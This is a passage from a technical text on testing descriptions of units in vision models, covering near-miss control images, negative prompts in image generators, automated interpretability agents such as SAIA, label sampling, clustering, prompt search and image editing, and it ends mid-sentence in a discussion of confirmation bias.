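Finding a particular confusion with random controls is even harder. Cats make up about 1% of the photographs without dogs, so a 95% chance of including even one cat requires about 300 random controls, and a single cat would barely change the score. Fifty cat images chosen on purpose give an AUC of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.03, which is easily distinguished from 0.94. For generated controls, the number of different concepts matters as well as the number of images, because fifty pictures of submarines mostly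 repeat the same comparison.

The AUC for a mixed control set is a weighted average of the AUCs for each kind of control. Researchers who know which kind each control image belongs to can calculate these separately without generating or labelling anything new. Reporting only the overall AUC hides which kinds of control the description fails on.

Anyone who publishes a score should say where the control images came from, how many there were, whether they were chosen by their activation, and whether any of them show the concept. It also helps to report the share of controls that activate the unit and the score of unrelated descriptions against the same controls. For the dog-and-cat unit, one could report that "dog" has an AUC of 0.94 against 9,900 photographs without dogs, 1.9% of which activate the unit, and an AUC of 0.50 against 100 photographs of cats, 90% of which activate it.

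## Testing specificity with near-miss images and negative prompts

Testing the dog-and-cat unit on cat images shows that "dog" is too narrow a description, but researchers have to think of including cats. Cat images are near-misses for "dog" because they lack the concept but share something that usually goes with it. Random sets of photographs contain few near-misses, so researchers usually have to make them.

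### Building near-misses from a description

Start by listing what usually comes with the concept. The photographs that activate the unit most and the generated concept images are good places to look, because anything that most of them share could be what activates the unit. Then write a prompt for each item on the list that shows it without the concept. For "dog", the result might look like this:

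| What comes with dogs | Near-miss prompt | What a strong response suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Background | "an empty lawn" | The unit responds to grass |
| Texture | "a fur coat on a hanger" | The unit responds to fur |
| Colour | "a brown leather armchair" | The unit responds to brown |
| Shape | "a balloon in the shape of a dog" | The unit responds to the outline |
| Related objects | "a collar and leash on a table" | The unit responds to collars or leashes |
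| Related animals | "a cat", "a wolf" | The unit responds to a wider category |

For some of these images, the experimenter needs to decide before the test whether they fit the description. Otherwise, a strong response to a balloon dog, for example, can be read as support for the description "dog" or as evidence against it. Cats are hard to interpret because they share fur, four legs and a similar face with dogs, and a unit that is active on cats may be responding to any of these. The list therefore also needs the fur coat, which shares only the fur.

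A weak response can also mislead. If a unit is inactive on empty lawns, grass alone does not activate it, but the unit may still need grass, for example if it responds only to dogs on grass. Testing this also requires images of dogs without grass.

### Crossing dogs with grass

The simplest complete design has four groups of images: dogs on grass, dogs elsewhere, grass without dogs, and neither. The table gives invented mean activations for four units.

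| Unit responds to | Dog on grass | Dog, no grass | Grass, no dog | Neither | Effect of dog | Effect of grass | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Dogs on grass | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Dogs or grass | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | −7 |

The main effect of dogs is the average of the two groups with dogs minus the average of the two groups without them. The main effect of grass is calculated the same way. The interaction measures how much more grass matters when there is a dog. It is the effect of adding grass to images with dogs minus the effect of adding it to images without them. For the dogs-on-grass unit, the interaction is (8 − 1) − (1 − 1) = 7.

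A test of dogs on lawns against controls with neither compares only the first and fourth groups. These differ by 7 for every unit in the table, so the test cannot tell the units apart. Adding empty lawns separates the units for "dogs" and "dogs on grass" from the other two, but does not separate "dogs" from "dogs on grass". Telling all four units apart requires all four groups. The last two units have the same main effects, so main effects alone cannot distinguish them.

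A unit's activations can show an interaction that is absent from the values used to compute them. Suppose a unit adds 4 for a dog and 4 for grass, subtracts 5, and, like many units, replaces any negative result with zero. Its activations are then 3 for dogs on grass and 0 for the other three groups, the same pattern as a unit that detects the combination itself. Before negative values are set to zero, the four numbers are 3, −1, −1 and −5, and the interaction is zero. These earlier values are worth checking too where they are available.

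Interactions are also harder to measure than main effects. If activations within each group have a standard deviation of 3 and each group has 25 images, the standard error is 0.6 for a main effect and 1.2 for the interaction. A test that measures the main effects well can therefore miss a moderate interaction.

Images without grass also need a background. If every dog without grass sits on a tiled floor, the test compares grass with tiles, so it is better to use several settings, such as sofas, beaches and snow, and to use the same ones for the images without dogs.

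### Why asking for "no dog" often produces a dog

Image generators given a prompt such as "a lawn with no dog" often include the dog anyway. In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) had people inspect images made from prompts of this kind by two recent generators, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. The unwanted content was still visible in 87.3% of the images. This content included attributes and relations, such as "not on the table", as well as objects, so the figure for objects alone may be different.

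The wording of a negative prompt matters somewhat. Gautam and colleagues also scored images automatically, on a scale where 1 means the content appears when requested and disappears when negated. All three open generators they tested scored higher when the prompt used a word with the opposite meaning, such as "dirty" for "clean", than when it used "no" or "not". This is a reason to prefer "an empty lawn", but no wording worked well. The open generators' best score was below 0.06, and two commercial systems, GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image, reached only about 0.09 overall. The scale is probably too harsh, because people counted 6.2% of image pairs as complete successes and the automatic method only 0.5%, but even 6.2% is far too low for making controls.

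*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) compared positive and negated prompts of equal complexity in eleven generator set-ups. For colours, accuracy fell from 85.0% for prompts like "a red cup" to 31.3% for prompts like "a non-red cup". Almost any other colour would have satisfied the second prompt, so the generators seem to react mainly to the word "red".

The text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers for the generator, may be part of the cause. Encoders from the CLIP family perform near chance on captions with negations. But when Elfatairy and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an encoder trained to handle negation, its overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. This suggests that a better encoder alone will not fix the problem, though the comparison isn't clean because the two versions also used different guidance settings.

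### How a negative prompt works

Many diffusion models also let the user exclude something by naming it in a separate field, the negative prompt. For a lawn without a dog, the user enters "a lawn" as the prompt and "dog" as the negative prompt. The user doesn't write "no dog" or "without a dog" in the negative prompt, because the sampling procedure does the excluding.

The procedure is an adaptation of classifier-free guidance. At each step, a diffusion model predicts how to change the noisy image. With ordinary guidance it does this twice, once for the prompt and once for an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. To use a negative prompt, the software puts the unwanted text in place of the empty prompt. As Guo and Du (2025), in *VSF*, write it, the result is

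guided prediction = N + λ × (P − N)

where P is the prediction for the prompt, N is the prediction for the negative prompt, and λ is the guidance weight. Suppose that, for one of the many numbers that make up an image, P is 5 and N is 3. With λ = 1, the guided prediction is 5, so the negative prompt has no effect. With λ = 4, it is 3 + 4 × 2 = 11, which is further from N than P is. A larger weight pushes harder away from the negative prompt, but it also pushes harder towards everything in the main prompt, so all groups in a test should use the same weight.

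The formula only works if the generator can use two predictions per step. Developers often distil a generator, which means training a faster version that needs only one to eight steps and a single prediction at each. Flux-Schnell, SD3.5-Large-Turbo and SDXL-Lightning normally run without this kind of guidance. Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized Attention Guidance*, add Flux-Dev, which lacks it even though it takes 25 steps. The standard versions of SDXL, which CoSy uses, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large support it. For other generators, researchers need to check the documentation of the exact version.

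Forcing guidance on a distilled model tends to fail. Guo and Du asked SD3.5-Large-Turbo for a Canadian winter landscape with "lake" as the negative prompt, using four steps and a weight of 2.8. The lake stayed and the trees became oversaturated. Guo and Du have developed replacements for guidance, as have Chen and colleagues, that push away from the negative prompt inside the generator's attention layers, where the image takes in information from the text. They make negative prompts usable in fast models but don't guarantee that the content disappears.

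### When the dog stays, or the lawn changes

Even standard guidance often fails to remove the content. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, generated images with Stable Diffusion 2, identified the objects in them, and tried to remove those objects with negative prompts. The object disappeared in about 63% of cases when GPT-4V, a model that can read images, checked the images, and in about 80% when people did. (The caption of the results table appears to swap the columns for the two methods compared; these figures follow from the reported ratios.) Essential parts are even harder to remove. On 200 difficult prompt pairs, such as a bike without wheels, Guo and Du report that standard guidance scored 0.300 at leaving out the unwanted content, compared with up to 0.545 for their own method.

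A few leftover dogs can change the result of the two-by-two test and make a correct description look unspecific. The unit that responds only to dogs has an activation of 8 for dogs and 1 otherwise. If 20% of the supposedly empty lawns contain a dog, their average activation rises from 1 to 2.4, and the unit seems to have a grass effect of 0.7 and an interaction of −1.4, although it doesn't respond to grass at all. If 87% contain a dog, as might happen with "no dog" in the main prompt, the average is 7.1 and the unit looks almost exactly like one that responds to dogs or grass.

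Ban and colleagues offer an explanation for some of the failures. The two predictions start from the same noisy image but do not otherwise interact, so the negative prompt can only cancel an object once its outline has begun to appear. In one example, "glasses" in the main prompt affected the correct part of the face within the first four of 30 steps, while "glasses" in the negative prompt did so only from the eighth. If the negative prompt takes effect too late, the object is nearly complete and only its details change. Using a negative prompt in only the first few steps sometimes had the opposite effect, producing an object that was absent without it.

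Even when a negative prompt removes an object, it often changes the rest of the picture. The early steps determine the layout, and the prompt can disturb it before it starts to act on the object. Ban and colleagues therefore tried applying the negative prompt only from step 5 to step 15. GPT-4V judged the resulting images closer to the originals than those from full-length negative prompts in about 83% of comparisons. However, objects disappeared less often, in about 54% of cases according to GPT-4V and 65% according to people.

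Every image therefore needs checking for what must be present as well as what must be absent, since an image that shows neither the dog nor the lawn is useless as a test of grass. Elfatairy and colleagues guard against a similar mistake, in which a generator satisfies "a non-wooden bench" by leaving out the bench.

They also found that the wording of the check matters. A vision-language model doing the check should be asked "Is the bench wooden?" rather than "Is the bench non-wooden?", because all eight models they tested agreed less with people on the negated question, by 1.3 to 18.8 points on a 100-point scale (Cohen's κ). Researchers should discard images based on this check, never because the unit was unexpectedly active, and should report how many they discarded.

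The remaining risk is that the negative prompt itself affects the unit, for example by changing the lighting or composition. If only the images without dogs have one, this effect becomes part of the apparent effect of dogs. One precaution is to give every group a negative prompt of the same length, with an irrelevant word wherever the relevant one is not needed:

| Group | Prompt | Negative prompt |
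|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | "a dog on a lawn" | "submarine, piano" |
| Dog, no grass | "a dog on a tiled floor" | "submarine, grass" |
| Grass, no dog | "a lawn" | "dog, piano" |
| Neither | "a tiled floor" | "dog, grass" |

This balances the presence of a negative prompt but not the side effects of its particular words. If lawns and daylight are common in pictures of dogs, the negative prompt "dog" may push an image away from them too. To measure these effects, a researcher can generate tiled floors with and without "dog" as the negative prompt, and keep only images that show no dog. Any difference in the unit's activation then comes from something else that the negative prompt changed. Using the same random seed for both versions makes the comparison more precise, because it usually keeps the layouts similar.

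If "an empty lawn" reliably produces lawns without dogs, none of this is necessary, and the plain prompt is the better choice.

### SAIA's predicted-high and predicted-low images

In work on describing units, "negative prompt" sometimes means an ordinary prompt for an image that should not activate the unit if the description is correct. For the description "dog", a researcher could use "a red submarine" and would enter it in the generator's main prompt field. Entering it in the negative prompt field would only steer the image away from submarines.

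In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) use the term in this second way when instructing their agent, SAIA. They generated its test images with FLUX.1-dev, the model that lacks classifier-free guidance, so the low-scoring images come from ordinary descriptions. They also tell SAIA to avoid phrases such as "remove ..." when using its image-editing tool and to write "replace ... with ..." instead.

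SAIA builds on an earlier agent called MAIA. It looks for attributes that raise or lower a model's score for an object, such as a classifier that gives vases a higher score when they hold flowers. Since it only needs one number per image, the same approach could test a hidden unit. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, runs the experiments by writing short programs that find the highest-scoring photographs, generate or edit images, and measure the model's scores. When it reaches a conclusion, a separate test begins:

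1. Another copy of the language model receives the conclusion and writes ten prompts for images that should score high and ten for images that should score low.
2. Both sets show the target object, but only the high set shows the suspected attribute. For a teddy-bear classifier that seems to prefer educational settings, one set shows teddy bears in such settings and the other shows them elsewhere.
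3. The model scores all 20 images. If the average scores of the two sets are far enough apart, SAIA keeps its conclusion.
4. If they are not, SAIA receives the images, prompts and scores, along with ten high-scoring photographs. It looks for what the high-scoring images have in common, whichever set they came from, and starts a new round of experiments.

In the teddy-bear example, the images that scored much higher than the others all showed a child interacting with the bear. SAIA used this to refine its hypothesis. SAIA can run for up to ten rounds, but most runs stop after two to four.

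The low-scoring images are good near-misses because they keep the object and leave out only the attribute under test. Comparing teddy bears in classrooms with random photographs would mostly measure the response to teddy bears. However, the two sets cover only two of the four combinations of object and attribute being present or absent. Neither set includes classrooms without teddy bears, so SAIA's final test cannot show whether a classroom alone would raise the score.

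The missing groups matter little in SAIA's own benchmark. Li and colleagues built 130 artificial models with 18 kinds of known dependency, such as a bird detector that scores birds higher on beaches. Each model combines an object detector with a second model that checks for the attribute, in this case the beach. The score is low if the object is missing, and reduced if the object is present without the attribute. The attribute alone therefore never produces a high score in these models, but it might in a real one.

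The main measure on this benchmark is the predictiveness score, which is the share of 20 new images, ten predicted high and ten predicted low, that score as predicted. SAIA's average rose over successive rounds of reflection, for both strong and weaker dependencies, and ended above those of three alternatives. The first looked only at the highest-scoring images, and the second was an agent like MAIA, with the same tools but no reflection. The third ran ten such agents and kept the description with the best predictiveness score, so SAIA's advantage doesn't come simply from having more attempts.

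This measure closely resembles the test SAIA uses to decide when to stop, so it may favour SAIA. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing the descriptions with the known answer. For strong dependencies, GPT-4 judged SAIA's description closer to the truth than the alternative's in about 60% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. Reflection seems to help, but the gain is modest by this measure.

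The gain was larger for five models that require two attributes at once, such as a bench detector that responds more strongly to wooden benches on beaches. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five, while the MAIA-style agent never did. For five other models, either attribute was enough. SAIA found both in only one of these, and the MAIA-style agent in none.

Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stops once it has found one sufficient attribute. In the two-by-two design, this can happen if the high set shows wooden benches and the low set happens to show metal benches away from beaches. The scores then differ as predicted, and there is no reason to keep testing. But SAIA found neither attribute in three of the five models, which stopping early can't explain. Their appendix describes another problem, in which SAIA settled on traditional park benches in natural settings for the detector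 that accepts either wood or a beach. Such benches are often wooden, so the description names a correlate of the cause.

SAIA's image generator also almost always produced a man when prompted for "a person wearing a tie", which makes it hard to discover that a tie detector prefers men. When Li and colleagues varied the share of men in the images, SAIA still found the dependency every time, but it needed more rounds when most images showed men. Prompts for near-miss images should therefore explicitly specify a woman wearing a tie.

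SAIA found dependencies in two widely used models as well: CLIP, and the object detector YOLOv8. The team then checked these on real photographs. The table shows the average scores with and without the suspected attribute:

| Model and target | Suspected attribute | Generated images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
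| YOLOv8, biker | Seen from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The differences go in the same direction on photographs as on generated images, but their sizes do not match. For CLIP they are smaller on photographs, and for "wine glass", a fifth target, the difference fell from 0.06 to 0.01. For YOLOv8 they are larger on photographs, perhaps because pedestrians at crosswalks also tend to be closer to the camera. A difference between generated images can show that a dependency exists, but it is a poor estimate of the dependency's strength on photographs.

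### AnyBottle's recolouring, texture swaps and crops

Editing an existing image is another way to make a near-miss, and it can leave more of the picture unchanged than generating a new one. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses edits to describe sparse autoencoder features. It builds a classifier from a small selection of these features, so it is practical to examine each one with an agent. The agent is an open-source version of MAIA with tools for generating and editing images, and it also receives a heat map of where each image activates the feature.

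Their prompt tells the agent to treat a label such as "dog" as a starting hypothesis and to find out which aspect of the object drives the activation. It lists five possibilities, with suggested experiments for most of them:

- **Colour:** recolour the image or turn it grey, and see whether the activation survives.
- **Texture or material:** swap or blur the texture while keeping the outline.
- **Shape:** find out whether the outline is enough, whatever fills it.
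- **Part or whole:** crop the image to a single part, such as the ears or snout, and compare it with the full object.
- **Background:** crop out the surroundings, or keep only the surroundings.

The agent must also state which attributes are not necessary to activate the feature. For example, colour is not necessary if a grey dog activates the feature as much as a brown one. The near-miss image of the brown armchair complements this by testing whether colour is enough.

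A drop in activation after an edit is harder to interpret. A dog with a brick texture is a strange image, and the network may process all such images poorly. One check is to apply the same edit to other objects and measure the activations of units with well-established descriptions. If those activations fall just as much, the original drop is weak evidence that the unit depends on texture in particular. Crops have a similar problem, because a snout that fills the frame is much larger than it was in the original image.

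The procedure is also less strict than the list suggests. Under the same prompt, the agent may skip experiments if it considers the top images decisive, and it should generate only a few images at a time. The agent reports its own confidence, and Stammer and colleagues leave verifying the resulting names to future work. So there is no evidence yet that recolouring, texture swaps and crops made AnyBottle's labels more accurate.

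## Testing necessity by looking for what the description misses

Images generated from "dog" can't reveal that cats also activate the unit, no matter how many are generated, and the generator's mistakes don't help. If it draws a cat beside the dog, the activation seems to come from the dog. If it draws a cat instead, the image still counts as a concept image, so the unit's response to the cat raises the score of "dog".

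Near-miss images can reveal a cause that the description misses, but only if someone thinks to test it. To find causes that nobody has thought of, a researcher has to start from images that activate the unit and then check whether the description fits them. These images can come from a photo collection or a generator, as long as the description plays no part in choosing them.

### Labelling the photographs that activate the unit

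The most direct test is to look at photographs that activate the unit and count those without a dog. In the dog-and-cat example, 278 of the 10,000 photographs activate the unit. A random sample of 90 of these would include about 29 dogs, 29 cats and 32 other things, so the cats would be easy to notice.

Taking the 90 photographs with the strongest activations instead could miss the cats completely. Suppose that, among the photographs that activate the unit, those of dogs produce an activation of 10 and all others produce 6. The 90 strongest then all show dogs, and the measured necessity is 1 instead of 0.32. The sample has to cover the whole range of activations that count as active.

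Oikarinen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, found a cheap way to collect labels across a unit's whole activation range. They scored explanations by the correlation between the unit's activation and the concept's presence over all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, because correlation passes both sanity checks.

Labelling a random sample of photographs is wasteful because most concepts are rare. If 50 of the 50,000 photographs show the concept, a random 90 will include none of them 91% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which means choosing the most informative photographs more often and then giving them less weight. The image-text model SigLIP first guesses how well the description fits each photograph. The chance of showing a photograph to raters is then roughly proportional to

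| activation × SigLIP score |

with both numbers expressed as standard deviations from their mean. A photograph that is 30 times as likely to be chosen as in a random sample counts one thirtieth as much. This reached the same accuracy with about 30 times fewer labels.

The raters, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, were wrong about 13% of the time. For a concept in 50 of 50,000 photographs, that error rate would produce about 6,500 false positives and only 44 true ones. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combined the votes using Bayes' rule. If 1% of photographs are expected to show the concept, two "yes" votes raise the probability that a photograph shows it to only 31%. If the starting probability from SigLIP is 50% for that photograph, the same two votes raise it to 98%. Using SigLIP's probabilities reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five.

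With 90 photographs per unit and two raters for each, testing one description cost $0.72. The main study tested five description methods on 100 units in each of two models and cost $720 in total. The researchers estimate that the same accuracy would otherwise have cost about $108,000. They still expected the estimated correlations to be off by 12% to 16% on average, based on a trial with five units that had clear concepts such as "lizard".

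The table shows the average correlations. "Ratings only" assumes that 1% of photographs show the concept, while "with SigLIP" uses SigLIP's estimate for each photograph.

| Method | ResNet-50, ratings only | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | ViT-B/16, ratings only | ViT-B/16, with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
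| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect (Bai and colleagues) | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Linear Explanations, an earlier method by two of the same researchers, normally describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". Here it came first even though it was limited to one concept. Oikarinen and colleagues think it did so because it is the only one of the five methods that fits the whole range of activations. The two methods that use large language models, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, focus on the images that activate a unit most strongly, which tends to make their descriptions too narrow.

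The winning method also chooses its concepts using SigLIP, so the columns with SigLIP may favour it. It also leads in the other two columns, but its lead over the runner-up there is only slightly larger than the standard error of the difference, assuming the two scores are independent. All the correlations are low. For comparison, the clearly incomplete description "dog" would have a correlation of 0.53 for the dog-and-cat unit. Rating errors and the use of a yes-or-no concept to predict a continuous activation partly explain the low correlations, but most of these descriptions probably leave out much of what activates their units.

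This sampling scheme is good for estimating a correlation but poor for finding exceptions, because it favours photographs that both activate the unit and fit the description. If SigLIP recognised dogs perfectly, about 85 of the 90 photographs chosen for the dog-and-cat unit would be dogs, and only one would be a cat. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried choosing photographs in proportion to the square of the activation, ignoring the description. This was less efficient for estimating the correlation, though still much better than random sampling. For the dog-and-cat unit, it would include about 28 cats, so it is better for testing necessity.

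### Describing activating images in clusters

After finding 188 photographs without dogs, a researcher still has to work out what they have in common. Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so someone who looks at all the photographs together may notice only the most common of these things. Sorting the photographs into groups first makes the others easier to see.

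*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus et al., 2025) does this for units in language models. PRISM takes 1,000 text excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of a unit's activations. A second model turns each excerpt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the k-means algorithm sorts these lists into five clusters. A language model then describes each cluster from its 20 most strongly activating excerpts.

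Like SIEVE, PRISM uses clusters. The PRISM paper does not test the method on vision models, but the same steps would work with photographs and a model such as CLIP. For the dog-and-cat unit, the clusters would probably separate dogs from cats. They might also separate indoor from outdoor photographs, because the grouping depends on CLIP's measure of similarity, which may not match what activates the unit.

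PRISM's results look better if only the best of a unit's five descriptions counts. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues scored each description by AUC, using newly written texts that fit it and a set of control texts. The table shows the averages for GPT-2 XL:

| Descriptions | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| PRISM's descriptions, reassigned to random units | 0.65 | 0.52 |

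An earlier method that gives one description per unit scored 0.64. PRISM scored far higher, at 0.85, but that score is for the best of its five descriptions. Taking the best of five raises the score a lot, since even descriptions written for other units reach 0.65 this way. On average, a single PRISM description is about as good as one from the earlier method, but the five together may cover more of what activates the unit.

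The AUC doesn't measure that coverage. A researcher could test it by taking new activating examples and calculating what share fit at least one of the five descriptions. That share is the necessity of the five descriptions joined by "or".

Clustering can also miss causes. PRISM always makes five clusters, so it will merge some of the causes of a unit that has eight and produce five similar descriptions for a unit that has one. A cause behind 1% of the sample contributes only ten excerpts, which will probably join a larger cluster. The language model may never receive them because it is given only the 20 strongest excerpts. Sampling from the top 1% can also exclude weaker causes. In the example where dogs activate the unit more strongly than cats, the top 1% of the 10,000 photographs would contain 90 dogs and only ten other images.

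Other results suggest that a single description often leaves something out. Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP in place of human raters to test a version of Linear Explanations that chooses from ImageNet labels. On ResNet-50, its correlation was 0.18 with one label per unit and 0.29 with an average of 4.4 labels. Zaigrajew and colleagues joined the three best concepts that LINE had found for each unit into one description. On ResNet-18, this raised the correlation from 0.057 to 0.097, but the AUC only from 0.97 to 0.98. More concepts do not always help. On ViT-B/16, INVERT's compound descriptions had a correlation of 0.11, compared with 0.13 for its single labels.

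### Searching for activating images with a generator

A generator can look beyond an existing collection if the search begins with the unit's activation and leaves the description out. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, do this by adjusting the prompt. DiffExplainer directly changes the numbers that stand for the prompt's words:

1. It generates an image from the current numbers.
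2. It runs the image through the vision model and records the unit's activation.
3. It works backwards through both models to find which small changes to the numbers would raise the activation.
4. It makes those changes and repeats the process with new random noise, so that the prompt works for many images rather than one.

The researcher then checks whether the resulting images fit the description. The images for an ImageNet classifier's "padlock" output showed a wood pattern and no padlock. A padlock is therefore not necessary to activate this output, and generating images of padlocks would not have revealed this.

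Pennisi and colleagues also automated the check. They generate ten images for a unit, use a segmentation model to mark any pixels that show the named object, and average the share of each image that those pixels cover. If the average is below a threshold, they conclude that the unit responds to something other than the object. The same check would work for a description such as "dog", but less well for "curly dense coat", which is harder to outline.

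The numbers that DiffExplainer finds need not correspond to real words, so the prompt can be unreadable. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search to real words. A language model fills the blanks in a sentence such as "a picture of a ... with ... and ...", and the search adjusts the model's word choices to raise the unit's activation. DEXTER takes about ten minutes per class.

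Carnemolla and colleagues applied DEXTER to the five hidden units that matter most for the class "dog sled" in an ImageNet classifier. None of the resulting images included a sled. They also searched for words that activate each output of a classifier trained to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds:

| Output | Words found |
|---|---|
| Waterbird | seas, sea, lake, harbor |
| Landbird | fence, woods, jungle, backyard |

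None of these words names a bird. In the training data, most waterbirds appear near water and most landbirds on land, so the classifier has apparently learned to use the background. But it has only two outputs, so it must assign even an empty lake to one of them. A high waterbird score for a lake is therefore less surprising than a strong response from a hidden unit would be.

A larger comparison covered 30 ImageNet classes. Human annotators had judged that the five most important hidden units responded to the object itself for 15 classes, and that all five responded to something else, such as the background, for the other 15. Carnemolla and colleagues generated 100 images per class from each kind of prompt and counted how many the classifier assigned to that class.

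| Prompt | Classes with units for the object | Classes with units for something else |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 86 | 43 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 79 | 41 |
| Words found by DEXTER | 88 | 63 |

The class name does almost as well as the search when the classifier relies on the object, but the search finds better words when the classifier relies on something else. The 20-point gap is what one would expect if the class names leave out important causes, but it is not conclusive because each group has only 15 classes, with large differences between them.

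A search for the highest activation tends to find only the strongest cause. If dogs activate a unit more strongly than cats, DEXTER will probably return "dog". For the bird classifier, Carnemolla and colleagues ran the search four times per output and excluded the words already found. The waterbird searches still returned four words for bodies of water and places beside them. Excluding a word still allows others with similar meanings, so in the dog example it might be better to penalise any image in which a separate model detects a dog.

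The search also depends on what the generator can draw and on the form of the prompt. DEXTER succeeded on an average of 44 images out of 100 with one blank in the prompt, compared with 75 with several, yet Carnemolla and colleagues used one blank for hidden units. DiffExplainer has more freedom, but Zaigrajew and colleagues point out that methods of this kind often raise the activation with visual noise. Noise that activates a dog unit disproves the claim that the unit responds only to dogs, but it reveals little about how the unit responds to ordinary photographs.

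### Removing the concept from a photograph

Another approach is to take a photograph that activates the unit, remove what the description names, and measure the activation again. Zaigrajew and colleagues did this for units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50. They took Places365 photographs that strongly activate a unit and instructed an image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, to remove the concept that LINE had assigned to the unit.

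Removing the volcano from one photograph and the steam train from another reduced the activation of the corresponding units to near zero. Removing or altering a barometer reduced the activation of a third unit. These results make it unlikely that the units were responding to the sky or another unedited part of the scene. They do not show that "volcano" is the right word, because removing a volcano also removes a mountain and any smoke above it.

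Zaigrajew and colleagues report several failures as well:

- For two units, the editor failed to remove the concept completely from some photographs.
- For another unit, it also changed unrelated parts of the scene, and the activation rose in one of six photographs.
- Some edited photographs had a different resolution from the original, which may have lowered the activation by itself.

They noticed the resolution problem when they tried to edit more photographs, and they recommend checking the edits by hand. They give examples but no success rate, so how often removal works is unclear. When the activation does not fall after an edit, the description may be wrong or the edit may have failed.

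As a control, the editor can remove something else of similar size from the same photograph and save the result at the same resolution. If this lowers the activation just as much, editing itself probably caused the drop seen after removing the volcano. This control works for a steam train in a landscape, but a photograph of a volcano may contain nothing else of similar size.

Even a perfect edit shows only what the unit needs in that photograph. Suppose the dog-and-cat unit has an activation of 8 if a dog or a cat is present and 0 otherwise:

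| Photograph | Before removing the dog | After removing the dog | Apparent result for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog alone | 8 | 0 | Necessary |
| Dog beside a cat | 8 | 8 | Not necessary |
| Cat alone | 8 | No dog to remove | Not tested |

The unit is the same in all three rows, and only the rest of the picture differs. If dogs and cats rarely appear together in the collection, the description "dog" will pass almost every time.

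The pooling rule matters when both animals are present. Suppose each covers ten of the 49 cells in a feature map, and each of those cells has the value 8. With maximum pooling, removing the dog leaves the activation at 8. With average pooling, which Zaigrajew and colleagues' units use, the activation falls from 3.3 to 1.6. A researcher might take this drop as partial support for the description "dog", although half of the original activation comes from the cat.

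If a photograph still activates the unit after a successful removal, something left in it may be the cause that the description misses. Removing the remaining objects one after another until the activation disappears can help identify that cause.

### When the search finds no exception

One clear photograph of a cat that activates the unit disproves "the unit is active only if there is a dog". But the photograph should have no dog in the background or on a poster, the activation should be about as high as for typical dogs, and other photographs of cats should give similar results. Labels from a single rater are not reliable enough for this. A rater with a 13% error rate who looked at 90 photographs of dogs would wrongly report about 12 as exceptions.

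Finding no exception is much weaker evidence. If a random sample of *n* activating photographs all show dogs, we can be 95% confident that the true share of exceptions is below about 3/*n*. This limit is 3.3% for 90 photographs, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. If the photographs were instead chosen because they activate the unit most strongly, they provide no such limit for weaker activations.

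The limit also applies only to the collection that the sample came from. A unit that is active only on dogs in ImageNet could still respond to medical scans or cartoons. A prompt search can test images outside the collection, but those images are not a random sample, so twenty searches that end in dogs do not give a comparable limit. The searches are stronger evidence if they started from different words and used different generators, and if some of them excluded dogs.

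## Confirmation bias when the hypothesis supplies the test

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule he had in mind, and asked them to find it. They could propose other triples, and he would tell them whether each one fit. The rule was "increasing numbers", but most people quickly guessed something like "increasing by 2" and proposed triples such as 6, 8, 10. These fit the real rule too, so the answer was always yes, and many people became confident after trying only triples of this kind.

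Every triple that increases by 2 also increases, so these tests could never reveal the mistake. A single test of 2, 4, 7 would have revealed it. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, a later psychology paper, notes that follow-up studies largely support Wason's conclusion that most people look for cases that confirm their favourite hypothesis and don't consider others.

A test with generated images can go wrong in the same way. Fifty generated dogs all activate the pets unit, so the description "dog" passes, just as "increasing by 2" passes with 6, 8, 10 when the actual rule is any increasing sequence.

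### When testing expected cases works

Klayman and Ha call this habit the positive test strategy and argue that it is often sensible. It was bound to fail with the rule Wason chose. If his rule had been "three even numbers", someone testing "increasing by 2" could have tried 1, 3, 5 and learned at once that the guess was wrong. They argue that people should test the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong, which are often cases that fit it.

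Their argument depends on how common the cases are. Write *a* for the share of all images that activate the unit, *p* for the share that fit the description, *s* for sufficiency, and *f* for the share of non-fitting images that activate the unit. Then

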